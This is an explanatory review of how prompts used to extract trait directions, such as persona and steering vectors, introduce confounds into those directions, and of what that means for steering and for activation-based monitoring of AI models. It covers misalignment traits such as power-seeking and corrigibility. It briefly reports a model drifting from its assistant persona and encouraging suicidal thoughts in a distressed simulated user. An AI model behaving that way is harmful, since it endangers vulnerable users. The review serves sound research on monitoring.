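# How extraction prompts confound trait directions in language models

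## How trait directions are made and what they are used for

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers often describe these models by their traits, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests. To measure or change a trait, many researchers represent it as a direction among the numbers that the model computes internally. They collect those numbers while the model answers under instructions to show the trait, and again under instructions to show the opposite. They then average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a trait direction, which some papers call a persona vector or a steering vector.

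Any difference between the two sets of instructions other than the trait is a confound, and it can enter the direction along with the trait. When researchers make many directions in the same way, the same confound can enter all of them and make unrelated traits look related.

### Activations, projections and cosines

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and the next layer takes these vectors as input. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers. One can picture an activation as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and a trait direction as an arrow in the same space.

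The projection of an activation $h$ onto a direction $d$ measures how far the activation lies along the arrow:

$$\text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of $d$. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0). Researchers use the projection as a trait score, so they take a higher projection onto a sycophancy direction as a sign of more sycophancy.

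The cosine compares two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors runs from -1 when they point in opposite directions, through 0 when they are perpendicular, to 1 when they point the same way. For example, the cosine of (3, 4) and (1, 0) is 0.6. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions almost never have a cosine above 0.1, so a cosine of 0.3 between two trait directions means that they have something in common, but we can't tell what it is from the cosine alone.

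### The extraction recipe

Most recent work follows a recipe that Runjin Chen and colleagues set out in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It relies on system prompts, which are texts placed ahead of the user's message to set how the model should behave. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study of how training data changes a model's behaviour, gives a version of the recipe in full:

1. The researchers give a second language model the name of a trait, such as "playful". It writes a one-sentence description of the trait, five pairs of system prompts and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair commands the trait and the other commands the opposite behaviour.
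2. The model under study answers 240 questions under each of the ten system prompts, which makes 2,400 answers per trait. The questions range over opinion, ethics, technical explanation and everyday advice, and they are the same for every trait.
3. A judge, which is another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers drop refusals. From the prompts that command the trait they keep answers scoring at least 50, and from the opposed prompts answers scoring at most 50.
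4. They run each surviving answer through the model again, with its system prompt and question in front, and average the activations at each layer over the tokens of the answer.
5. They average again over all the answers in each group and subtract.

The groups are the two arms of the contrast. With $P$ for the answers in the positive arm, $N$ for those in the negative arm and $h_i$ for the averaged activation of answer $i$ at a given layer, the direction for trait $t$ is a difference of means:

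$$V_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

The average in step 4 leaves out the tokens of the system prompt, but the prompt still affects the activation of every token in the answer, because a model computes each activation from all the text before it. The filter in step 3 is also unreliable, because the procedure uses the unfiltered set if fewer than five answers pass in either arm, as happened for the trait "evil".

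For harmlessness, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, contrast a prompt beginning "You are a safe, responsible AI" with one beginning "You have no safety constraints". Some researchers contrast two tasks and leave the system prompt unchanged. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These requests differ in formality, but also in medium, reader and probably the length of answer they call for, and the subtraction can't isolate the difference the researcher wanted.

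### The extraction template

An extraction template is everything that stays the same when researchers make directions for several traits. It can include the wording of the prompts, the questions, the filter, the token positions and the layer. The way of writing prompts nearly always stays fixed, because researchers give one prompt-writing model the same instructions to produce the pairs for every trait. The judge, its cut-off score and the choice of tokens nearly always stay fixed too. The questions and the layer are kept the same less consistently.

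Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made directions for 53 traits, from empathy in a clinician to patience in a schoolteacher, and wrote separate questions for each. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, studied seven traits in models that write and grade short school answers, and used one fixed layer near the middle of each model. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) instead picks the best layer for each of eight traits related to mental-health crises. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, worked with the ten poles of the Big Five, the standard five-dimension model of human personality.

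| Source | Traits | Questions | Tokens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anatomy of Post-Training* | 240 | one list of 240 for all traits | answer | one for all traits |
| Zeng and colleagues | 53 | 40 for each trait | answer | several tried; one shared layer for pairs of traits |
| Feng and colleagues | 10 | 40, half of them for extraction | answer | one for all traits |
| *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering* | 8 | 40 for each trait | answer | chosen for each trait |
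| Wu and Henriksson | 7 | 20 | answer | one for all traits |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 7 | 30 | last token before the answer | one for all traits |

Nghiem and colleagues change the recipe the most. They read the activation just before the model starts to answer, so they have no answers to average or to filter with a judge.

The choice of layer can matter a great deal. When Feng and colleagues added their "careless" direction to a model's activations at layer 15, a judge scored the carelessness of its answers at 15.6 out of 100. When they added it at layer 20 with the same strength, the score was 84.4. The choice of model used to write the prompts mattered less. With prompts from four different models, the average score on a personality benchmark ranged from 8.93 to 9.60. But all four models followed the same template, so the comparison doesn't measure the template's effect.

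### Steering, monitoring and comparing variants

Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha V_t$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes toward the opposite trait. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tried this on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. The judge's score for sycophancy rose from 3.6 to 63.9 out of 100, while the score for "evil" rose only from 0 to 14.1.

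A rise like the one for sycophancy is good evidence that the direction affects the trait, but the direction may also affect other things. Wu and Henriksson found that steering Qwen3-4B, another small open model, toward humour made its school answers much worse, and that steering it toward seriousness also made them worse. They concluded that steering often disturbs the model in general, beyond changing its style.

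To monitor a model, researchers track the projection over time without changing the activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a direction that separates a model's default behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when it plays other characters, and computed the average projection for each turn of a conversation. In one exchange between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the projection drifted away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range along this direction reduced such responses.

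Trait directions also serve to compare fine-tuned variants, which are copies of a model that have had further training on particular datasets. The aim is to see which traits change together. Nghiem and colleagues made directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence, all from the original model. During fine-tuning they stopped at regular intervals, ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, and took the average activation $\bar h$. The score for each trait is the change in projection since the start:

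$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{variant}} - \bar h_{\text{original}}) \cdot d_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the trait direction scaled to length 1. Each variant therefore gets seven numbers. Across 48 training runs, one pattern, in which harmlessness and helpfulness fell while power-seeking rose, explained 78.6% of the variation in these numbers.

Some of this joint movement could occur because the directions are not perpendicular, so a shift along one also changes the measurement along any direction it overlaps with. Nghiem and colleagues corrected for this overlap and still found one dominant pattern in each model, so overlap explains at most part of the joint movement in their data.

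*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) approaches the same question without extraction prompts. It takes 24 variants of one model, each fine-tuned for a different trait, and uses the shift in activations from each fine-tuning as that trait's direction. The groups of traits found in these shifts only partly matched the groups found in the variants' behaviour.

### Why activation scores looked attractive

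The older methods score a variant by giving it a questionnaire or having a judge read its answers. Both take time because someone must generate and score text for every variant and every trait. Nghiem and colleagues cite the time required as one reason for using activations instead. They also wanted scores that depend less on how a model behaves during evaluation.

There is a further difficulty, which psychologists know well from work on people. Scores vary partly because the trait varies and partly because of how someone measured it. The second part is method variance. Suppose that the scores for two unrelated traits both contain the same contribution $M$ from the method:

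$$s_a = T_a + M, \qquad s_b = T_b + M$$

If the traits are also unrelated to $M$ and vary equally, the correlation between the scores is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(M)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(M)}$$

When the method contributes as much variation as the trait does, two unrelated traits correlate at 0.5. (The classic check is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations that covers several traits and several ways of measuring each.)

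In a questionnaire, $M$ might be a tendency to agree with any statement. A model with that tendency scores high on modesty and boldness if agreement counts toward both. When a judge rates the answers, $M$ might be a bias toward long or polished ones, which raises the scores for several traits at once.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows that a questionnaire can be internally consistent and still match behaviour poorly. Earlier studies had mostly given models personality tests designed for people, so their failures might have come from asking about the wrong traits. Contreras wrote 300 new items about language model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness,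 boldness and verbosity. The instrument did extremely well on the usual internal checks. Items within a group agreed closely, and the same groups reappeared when Contreras split the data in half.

Contreras then collected 2,500 answers from the same models to ordinary requests. A panel of three judge models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and judge ratings of a model agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of .51. The questionnaire scores barely agreed with the human ratings, with an average correlation of .09 (95% confidence interval -.07 to .18). The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, so noise in them does not explain the low agreement. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, though that figure is uncertain with only 25 models.

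Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored slightly below average for guardedness on the questionnaire, but the human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

Item format was also a source of method variance. Most items were statements to agree or disagree with, but some described a scenario and offered four courses of action. Both kinds covered the same behaviours, but the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other, with an average correlation of -.067, so changing the format was enough to change which models seemed to have a trait.

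On responsiveness, which is close to general helpfulness, the questionnaire scores correlated .53 with the judge models' ratings and only .18 with the human ratings. Questionnaires and judge models may therefore share something that human raters lack. Contreras treats this as suggestive, since 25 models are too few to rule out the possibility that all three measured the same underlying trait with different amounts of noise.

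To get an activation score, the researcher runs some neutral prompts and computes a projection. This is appealing because the variant doesn't have to describe itself and no judge has to mark its answers.

Activation scoring does not use a judge, but the standard recipe for extracting trait directions did. One model wrote the prompts for every trait, and one judge decided which answers to keep. The researchers also averaged over the same kind of tokens each time, often at the same layer. If these common choices leave the same component in every direction, a model variant that shifts along that component will change its score on every trait, and unrelated traits would appear to change together. The same thing happens on a questionnaire when a model agrees with every item. A shared extraction template may therefore bring back the method variance that activation scores seemed to avoid. If it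 does, the remaining question is how much of the apparent connection between traits it explains.

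## What subtraction cancels and what it keeps

Subtracting one average activation from another removes whatever the two averages have in common. If both arms of a contrast use the same questions, the content of the questions mostly disappears. Anything that differs consistently between the arms remains, whether or not the researcher meant to measure it.

### The direction as a sum

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Both sentences mention a chef, so subtraction cancels the chef. Averaging over 100 different subjects leaves little besides the difference between happy and sad. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example in which subtraction keeps an unwanted difference. If the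 prompts for an age direction contrast young women with old men, the direction changes the gender of the people in the images along with their age.

Suppose the activation of answer $i$ is the sum of contributions from the question ($q_i$), the trait, and other properties of the answer, plus random variation $\varepsilon_i$.

$$h_i = q_i + a_i u_t + \sum_k b_{ik} u_k + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_t$ is a vector of length 1 that points along the trait, and $a_i$ is how strongly the answer shows it. Each other property $k$, such as length, has its own direction $u_k$ and its own level $b_{ik}$. Averaging over the positive arm $P$ and the negative arm $N$ and then subtracting gives

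$$V_t = (\bar a_P - \bar a_N)\,u_t + \sum_k (\bar b_{k,P} - \bar b_{k,N})\,u_k + (\bar q_P - \bar q_N) + (\bar\varepsilon_P - \bar\varepsilon_N)$$

The question term is zero if every question appears equally often in both arms. For a property of the answers, subtraction keeps only the difference in its average level between the arms, so even a very noticeable property cancels if both arms have it equally.

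Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, also write the difference between two activations as a weighted sum of concept directions. They don't assume the directions are perpendicular, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions and a model may represent more concepts than that.

Treating the effects of the question and the prompt as a sum is a simplification, because a command to be playful might lengthen answers to everyday questions but not to technical ones. The average of such changes still differs between the arms, so subtraction doesn't remove it from the direction.

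Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the difference of means is the single vector that moves negative examples onto their positive partners with the smallest average squared error. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same constant vector, the method recovers that vector exactly. But that vector contains every consistent difference between the arms, including those unrelated to the trait. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing as common ones. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds topic and writing style, and notes that imbalances can remain even after researchers try to balance the data.

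### A worked example

Suppose that activations have just three perpendicular axes: the trait, instruction-following and length. The numbers here are invented. In the positive arm, a system prompt commands the trait, and the answers average (1.0, 0.9, 0.4). They show the trait, they follow a special instruction and they are somewhat long. In a neutral arm with no special instruction, the answers average (0, 0.1, 0). The difference is (1.0, 0.8, 0.4), and its cosine with the trait axis is

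$$\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.4^2}} \approx 0.75$$

If the second prompt commands the opposite trait instead of being neutral, the model follows an instruction in both arms. Subtraction then cancels most of the instruction-following, and the trait difference doubles.

| Arm subtracted | Its average | Resulting direction | Cosine with trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (0, 0.1, 0) | (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.75 |
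| Opposite, obeyed equally well | (-1.0, 0.8, 0.2) | (2.0, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.99 |
| Opposite, obeyed poorly | (-0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | (1.3, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.90 |

The effect on trait scores can be large. Suppose a fine-tuned variant moves one unit along the instruction-following axis and doesn't change on the trait. Its score on the direction made with the neutral arm rises by 0.60, while a real one-unit increase in the trait would raise that score by 0.75. On the direction made with an opposite prompt that the model obeys well, the same variant's score rises by only 0.05.

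The good result with opposite prompts requires the model to follow both prompts about equally well, but a model trained to be honest may not fully follow a prompt to deceive. The last row of the table shows what happens in that case. The opposite must also lie on the same axis as the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026), for example, contrasts "evil" with "harmless", but a harmless answer may be cautious as well as free of malice. If so, caution enters the direction with a negative sign.

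The trait and instruction-following axes may also overlap. If their cosine were 0.3, the direction made with the neutral arm would have a cosine of 0.82 with the trait instead of 0.75. This higher cosine would make the direction look better, even though it would contain exactly as much instruction-following as before.

### Noise and bias

The random part of the decomposition shrinks as researchers collect more answers. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studies directions that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from randomly chosen reference examples. It proves that the variance of a difference of means falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of reference examples, so four times as many examples halve the typical error. The direction converges to a fixed limit, but that limit still contains the confounds. If 80% of the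 positive answers are long but only 30% of the negative answers are, a larger sample measures that difference more precisely without removing it.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering improved with more contrasting examples, even though the average difference between the arms got smaller. This would be expected if the extra examples were averaging out noise.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many pairs of examples a stable direction needs and how much the direction depends on the prompts. For each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open model, Braun compared directions from small samples with one from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair direction. When the prompts explicitly told the model to show or avoid the behaviour,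 and Braun read the activation just before the model answered, 10 pairs were usually enough.

Braun then made directions for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. The cosines between directions for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this spread arose because Braun read some activations at the answer and others just before it. But even the directions read just before the answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. Two directions with a cosine of 0.44 can't both have a cosine above 0.85 with the same trait axis, so at least one must contain a good deal besides the trait, even if repeating the extraction gives almost the same direction every time.

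A common check is to split the data in half, compute a direction from each half and compare the two. This detects noise, but both halves contain the same confounds, so it can't detect the bias they cause.

### How filtering can add a confound

Filtering answers by a judge's score is useful because it removes those that don't show the trait. If only half the answers in the positive arm of the worked example showed the trait, its average level would be 0.5 instead of 1.0, and the cosine of the neutral contrast would fall from 0.75 to 0.49 with the other numbers unchanged. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider this filter essential for models early in training, which often fail to produce the trait. They also filter for coherence.

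But a filter can create a difference between the arms that wasn't there before. Suppose that the judge adds 10 points to every long answer, and that the researcher uses the recipe's cut-off of 50. Before filtering, half the answers in each arm are long:

| Arm | True trait level | Length | Judge's score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45 | short | 45 | no |
| Positive | 45 | long | 55 | yes |
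| Positive | 60 | short | 60 | yes |
| Positive | 60 | long | 70 | yes |
| Negative | 30 | short | 30 | yes |
| Negative | 30 | long | 40 | yes |
| Negative | 45 | short | 45 | yes |
| Negative | 45 | long | 55 | no |

After filtering, two thirds of the positive answers are long, compared with one third of the negative answers. The direction therefore includes length, even though the prompts had no effect on it. A judge that favors vivid wording would add style to the direction in the same way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may systematically favor some ways of expressing a trait.

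The evidence on whether current judges favour length is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one was more elaborate but added no new facts. Three judges preferred the longer answers, with bias scores of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.44, where 0 means no preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but warns against generalising to other tasks and rubrics. Both papers had judges choose between two answers, whereas a trait filter scores one answer at a time against a rubric, so neither result shows how large the problem is for trait directions.

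Filtering the answers can also stop the questions from cancelling. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping a question only if both its positive and its negative answer pass, so every remaining question appears in both arms. *Anatomy of Post-Training* filters each answer separately. If few of the playful answers to technical questions pass, the positive arm will have more everyday questions than the negative arm, and the "playful" direction will partly encode the topic.

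*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared several stricter filter cut-offs, but the saved activations came only from answers that passed the original filter. The paper notes that the comparison therefore doesn't rule out effects of the original filter. A proper test would compare directions made from filtered and unfiltered answers.

### A steering direction that captured a label

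In an audit, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found that a confound accounted for nearly all of a direction's apparent success (*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*). The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on nearly all the entailment items but on none of the 4,957 contradictions.

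Yuan and Vlachos made a direction from the difference between the model's average activations in successful and failed cases. Adding it to the activations on the contradiction items raised accuracy on those items to 100%. This gain could have come from better reasoning or from a preference for the word "contradiction". The subtraction couldn't separate the two, because success and failure coincided almost perfectly with which label the model wrote.

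The researchers applied the direction to 500 entailment items to test whether it improved the model's reasoning or made it favor the label "contradiction". Better reasoning should not have reduced accuracy on these items, but a preference for the label should have. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

Other checks supported the same explanation. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the label's logit (the score a model gives each possible token when choosing the next one) gave the same accuracy as steering. Steering only at the token where the model wrote its label produced the full improvement, and steering only while it wrote out its reasoning produced none.

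Changing the extraction method didn't help either. Yuan and Vlachos made another direction with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, and accuracy on the entailment items fell to 44.2%. When they used a direction made from a dataset of more natural sentences, accuracy on items the model had handled well fell to 35.4%.

The main result comes from one small model, and the confound was unusually complete. In most trait extraction, the trait and the confounds coincide only partly, so the extracted direction probably contains a mixture of them. The audit worked because Yuan and Vlachos found cases where the correct answer and the suspected confound did not coincide. The original test could not distinguish the two because it used only contradictions.

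### Why successful steering is not enough

It is tempting to treat successful steering as proof that a direction represents its trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that it can't be, because many different directions have the same effect on a model's outputs. For small changes, the logits $o$ after steering are approximately

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

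where $J$ is a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Steering with $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$ therefore gives the same outputs as steering with $v$, so no test of the outputs can show which of these directions is right.

The proof requires that such a $v_0$ exist and have no effect on the outputs for any prompt, since $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. It may not exist, because a model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand numbers in each activation, so every direction could have some effect. The paper points out that activations in Llama-3.1-8B vary substantially along only about 60 of their 4,096 dimensions, but moving the activations along one of the other dimensions can still affect the outputs. The paper acknowledges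 that it hasn't verified the connection between low variation and lack of effect.

Its experiments are also less conclusive than they appear, because the scoring may have been too insensitive to detect the steering. Adding random perpendicular vectors to trait directions in two models changed the trait scores of the steered text by only about 0.1 standard deviations on average. Directions from two extraction methods also gave similar scores, although their cosines were between -0.54 and 0.32. But the random vectors did change the outputs. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, adding one moved the logits almost as far as the original steering had (40.9 compared with 43.7). A random vector used alone also scored at least 95% as well as the extracted direction, even though there is no reason for a random vector to make text more formal.

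Braun's results are more convincing evidence for the practical point because they include a comparison with no steering. All seven types of prompt produced directions that moved the model's answers the intended way on average, and none was clearly best, although some of the directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. Steering was unreliable with all of them, and about a third of individual answers moved the wrong way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found something similar in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public snapshots from its training. Trait directions from very early snapshots had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining but still steered the finished model.

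*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a vector that reliably controls whether a model uses tools but is nearly perpendicular to the activations at the steps where the model uses them. The paper concludes that the vector doesn't correspond to a stable concept direction. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector made from one benchmark worked on another despite pointing in a different direction from that benchmark's own vector. The two vectors came from different layers, though, which could explain the low cosine similarity between them.

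Successful steering shows that a direction contains something that increases the trait, but not that it contains only the trait. In the worked example, steering with (1.0, 0.8, 0.4) adds as much of the trait as steering with (1.0, 0, 0). A judge that scores only the trait would give both sets of answers the same score, even if one set were longer and more obedient.

The problem is worse when researchers use the direction to score activations. If the model's later layers were completely unaffected by the length axis, removing length from the direction would not change steering. But length would still affect the projection, so a variant that had moved along the length axis would get a different trait score. A direction can therefore pass every steering test and still give misleading scores when researchers use it to monitor a model or compare variants.

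## Instruction-following and the effect of assigning any character

The worked example treated instruction-following as a single axis. In a real extraction, a system prompt such as "be playful" can change the activations in three ways unrelated to playfulness. The text before the answer contains an instruction, the model follows it, and in doing so the model may stop behaving like the assistant its developers trained it to be. These effects usually occur together, but they cancel under different conditions.

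### Presence, obedience and departure from the default

An instruction can affect a model even if the model doesn't obey it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions, scores whether an answer is of the requested type separately from whether it is correct. A model that names the wrong city when asked for a capital has still registered what kind of answer the instruction calls for. Similarly, a model told to be malicious may register the command and still give kind advice.

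The presence of an instruction cancels when both arms contain one of the same form, but not when the negative arm has no system prompt. Obedience cancels only if the model follows both prompts about equally well, as in the worked example. The judge's filter can't guarantee this, because a cut-off of 50 keeps an answer that scores 55 for the trait as well as one that scores 95.

Departure from the default is harder to cancel, because both prompts would have to move the model equally far from its usual behaviour. When Lu and colleagues had a model write opposed prompts for 240 traits, they showed it an example pair for "impolite". The positive prompt was for impolite or harsh responses, and the negative prompt was for responses that "remain polite and respectful". Most assistant models are polite by default, so only the positive prompt moves them away from it, and subtraction leaves that departure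 in the trait direction.

If a model already has a trait, the negative prompts move it further from its default behavior than the positive prompts do, so the trait direction has a negative component along the departure axis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that commands to be impolite or agitated each move a model 0.8 units along this axis, while commands to be polite or calm move it only 0.1. If the positive and negative prompts also differ by 1.2 units in the trait itself, the impolite direction is (1.2, 0.7) and the calm direction is (1.2, -0.7), with the trait first and departure second. When these directions are scaled to unit length, a fine-tuned variant that moves one unit along the departure axis scores 0.50 higher on impoliteness and 0.50 lower on calm, although neither trait has changed.

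| Contrast | Presence | Obedience | Departure from default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait prompt and no system prompt | remains | remains | remains |
| Trait prompt and "You are a helpful assistant" | mostly cancels | remains | remains |
| Trait prompt and an opposite that describes the default | cancels | unclear | remains |
| Two opposed prompts, both unusual for the model | cancels | cancels if the model obeys both equally | mostly cancels |

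It is unclear whether the third row involves obedience, because a model that is already polite can comply with a request to be polite without changing its behaviour. We don't know whether its activations then resemble those of a model that had to change its behaviour to comply.

### A shift that every trait prompt produced

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, measured how much of a prompt's effect is common to all traits. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too, although no list mentions them. They wanted to know whether banning particular characters from the lists would stop the transfer, so they had to separate the effect of one trait from the effect of any trait prompt.

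Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B received system prompts for 16 traits. Eight were a love of a rare animal, such as the raven or the snail, and eight were emotions, such as anger or calm. The control prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The models then continued lists in six formats that contain no words: three-digit numbers, punctuation marks, arithmetic operators, hexadecimal codes, DNA-like strings and single lines of code.

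The share of the reproducible shift from the control that was common to all traits ranged from 77% for operators to 95% for hexadecimal codes, and was 81% for numbers. The paper lists these percentages under output statistics, so they appear to describe what the models wrote, not shares of an activation vector.

Different trait prompts also changed the activations in similar ways. When Kim and Choi subtracted the activation under the control prompt from the activation under each trait prompt, the differences had cosines of 0.56 to 0.96 with one another. They then tested 60 traits, including colours, countries and kinds of weather, while the models wrote numbers. One common component had a cosine of 0.74 with each trait's change in Qwen and 0.94 in Llama. Squaring these cosines shows that the component accounts for about 55% of the squared length of a typical change in Qwen and 88% in Llama.

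The attitude in the prompt made little difference. Prompts about loving, hating or often thinking about a target changed the activations in similar ways, with cosines of 0.81 to 0.89, so directions for love and hatred made by this method would be closely related. Adding more clauses about the target strengthened the shared component. More random output didn't explain this component, because raising the sampling temperature (which makes a model's choices more random) moved the activations for number lists only weakly in the same direction and moved those for DNA-like strings in the opposite direction.

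Kim and Choi describe the shared component as a general effect of attending to a target. This description fits Llama better than Qwen. In Llama, any sentence with a target produced the component, whatever the attitude. In Qwen's number lists, a sentence about love with no target produced 81% of it, while a sentence about hatred produced only 45% and pointed in a rather different direction. In another analysis of Qwen, the trait word accounted for 0.72 of the component and the "helpful assistant" wording for 0.27, so part of the component may come from the control prompt.

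To isolate the trait-specific part, Kim and Choi ran the same answers through the model under different system prompts, so that only the prompt differed. They then subtracted another trait's difference from the first:

$$u = (h_{\text{raven}} - h_{\text{neutral}}) - (h_{\text{snail}} - h_{\text{neutral}}) = h_{\text{raven}} - h_{\text{snail}}$$

Subtracting the snail difference from the raven difference cancels the neutral activation and everything the two prompts have in common, including anything about animals in general. The result also contains the snail trait with a negative sign, so it measures a contrast between the two traits rather than the raven trait alone. Other analyses subtracted the average difference for all eight traits in the group, which spreads the negative part over the whole group.

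The trait-specific part was reliable. As Kim and Choi banned one character after another from the lists, this part stayed closer to the same trait's original vector than to any of the other seven traits' vectors, at every stage and in both models. It also reflected what the trait meant. Models told to love heavy or fast animals tended to write larger numbers, and this tendency correlated at 0.50 with the logarithm of the animal's weight. Removing the shared direction erased the changes common to all traits but kept this correlation, while removing the trait's own direction erased the correlation but kept the common changes.

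However, this part identified the animal better than the attitude toward it. The patterns for loving an animal and for often thinking about it correlated at 0.46 to 0.78. Researchers studying a personality trait are interested in the manner of behaving, so subtracting the shared part could remove something they wanted to keep.

The shared part coincided with a change in behaviour: models with a trait prompt followed the pattern of the list less closely. Sequences that only rose or only fell became 2.0 to 3.0 percentage points rarer, and sequences with equal steps became 0.9 to 1.7 points rarer. This happened in all six formats. Because the user had asked the model to continue the list, a trait prompt seems to make the model follow the user's request slightly less closely, even when the trait is irrelevant to the request.

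These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary trait directions. The traits were one-line preferences and emotions, and models have little opportunity to express these in a list of numbers, so the trait-specific part is small. The negative arm was a neutral prompt, so the departure from the default could not cancel out as it might with two opposed prompts. The main activation comparisons also used the final layer, whereas most trait directions come from earlier layers, and both models are small.

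### The same pattern in ordinary answers

A second study found a large shared component when models answered questions in normal prose. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) made vectors for six roles: two professors, a corporate lawyer, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the same 90 questions in every role and under a default prompt. For each role, the researchers subtracted the default activation from the role activation on the same question.

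The shared direction is the average of the six vectors. It accounted for 36% to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65% to 84% in Llama. Averaging alone produces some overlap, but six perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have only a sixth of their squared length, or 17%, along their average. The vectors therefore have more in common than averaging explains, although some of this may reflect similarity between jobs such as law professor and general professor.

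Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then steered Qwen with each part separately. A judge scored whether the answers fully expressed the intended role.

| Vector added | Gain in successful answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Whole role vector | 22.8 |
| Role-specific part | 16.9 |
| Shared part | 4.4 |
| Random vector | 2.4 |

The shared part had little effect, although the researchers added it at a slightly greater length than the role-specific part. But the judge checked for a particular role, so the test would mostly fail to detect a change if the shared part made the model less like an assistant without making it more like a cashier.

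The researchers could not say what the shared direction contains. Neither answer length nor format explains it, because its strength was only weakly related to length and both prompts included the same format instruction. Qwen's default system prompt has a sentence that identifies the model. The role prompts replace that sentence, so Qwen's vectors may partly encode its absence. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama has no such sentence and its shared component was larger.

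### How the Assistant Axis was made

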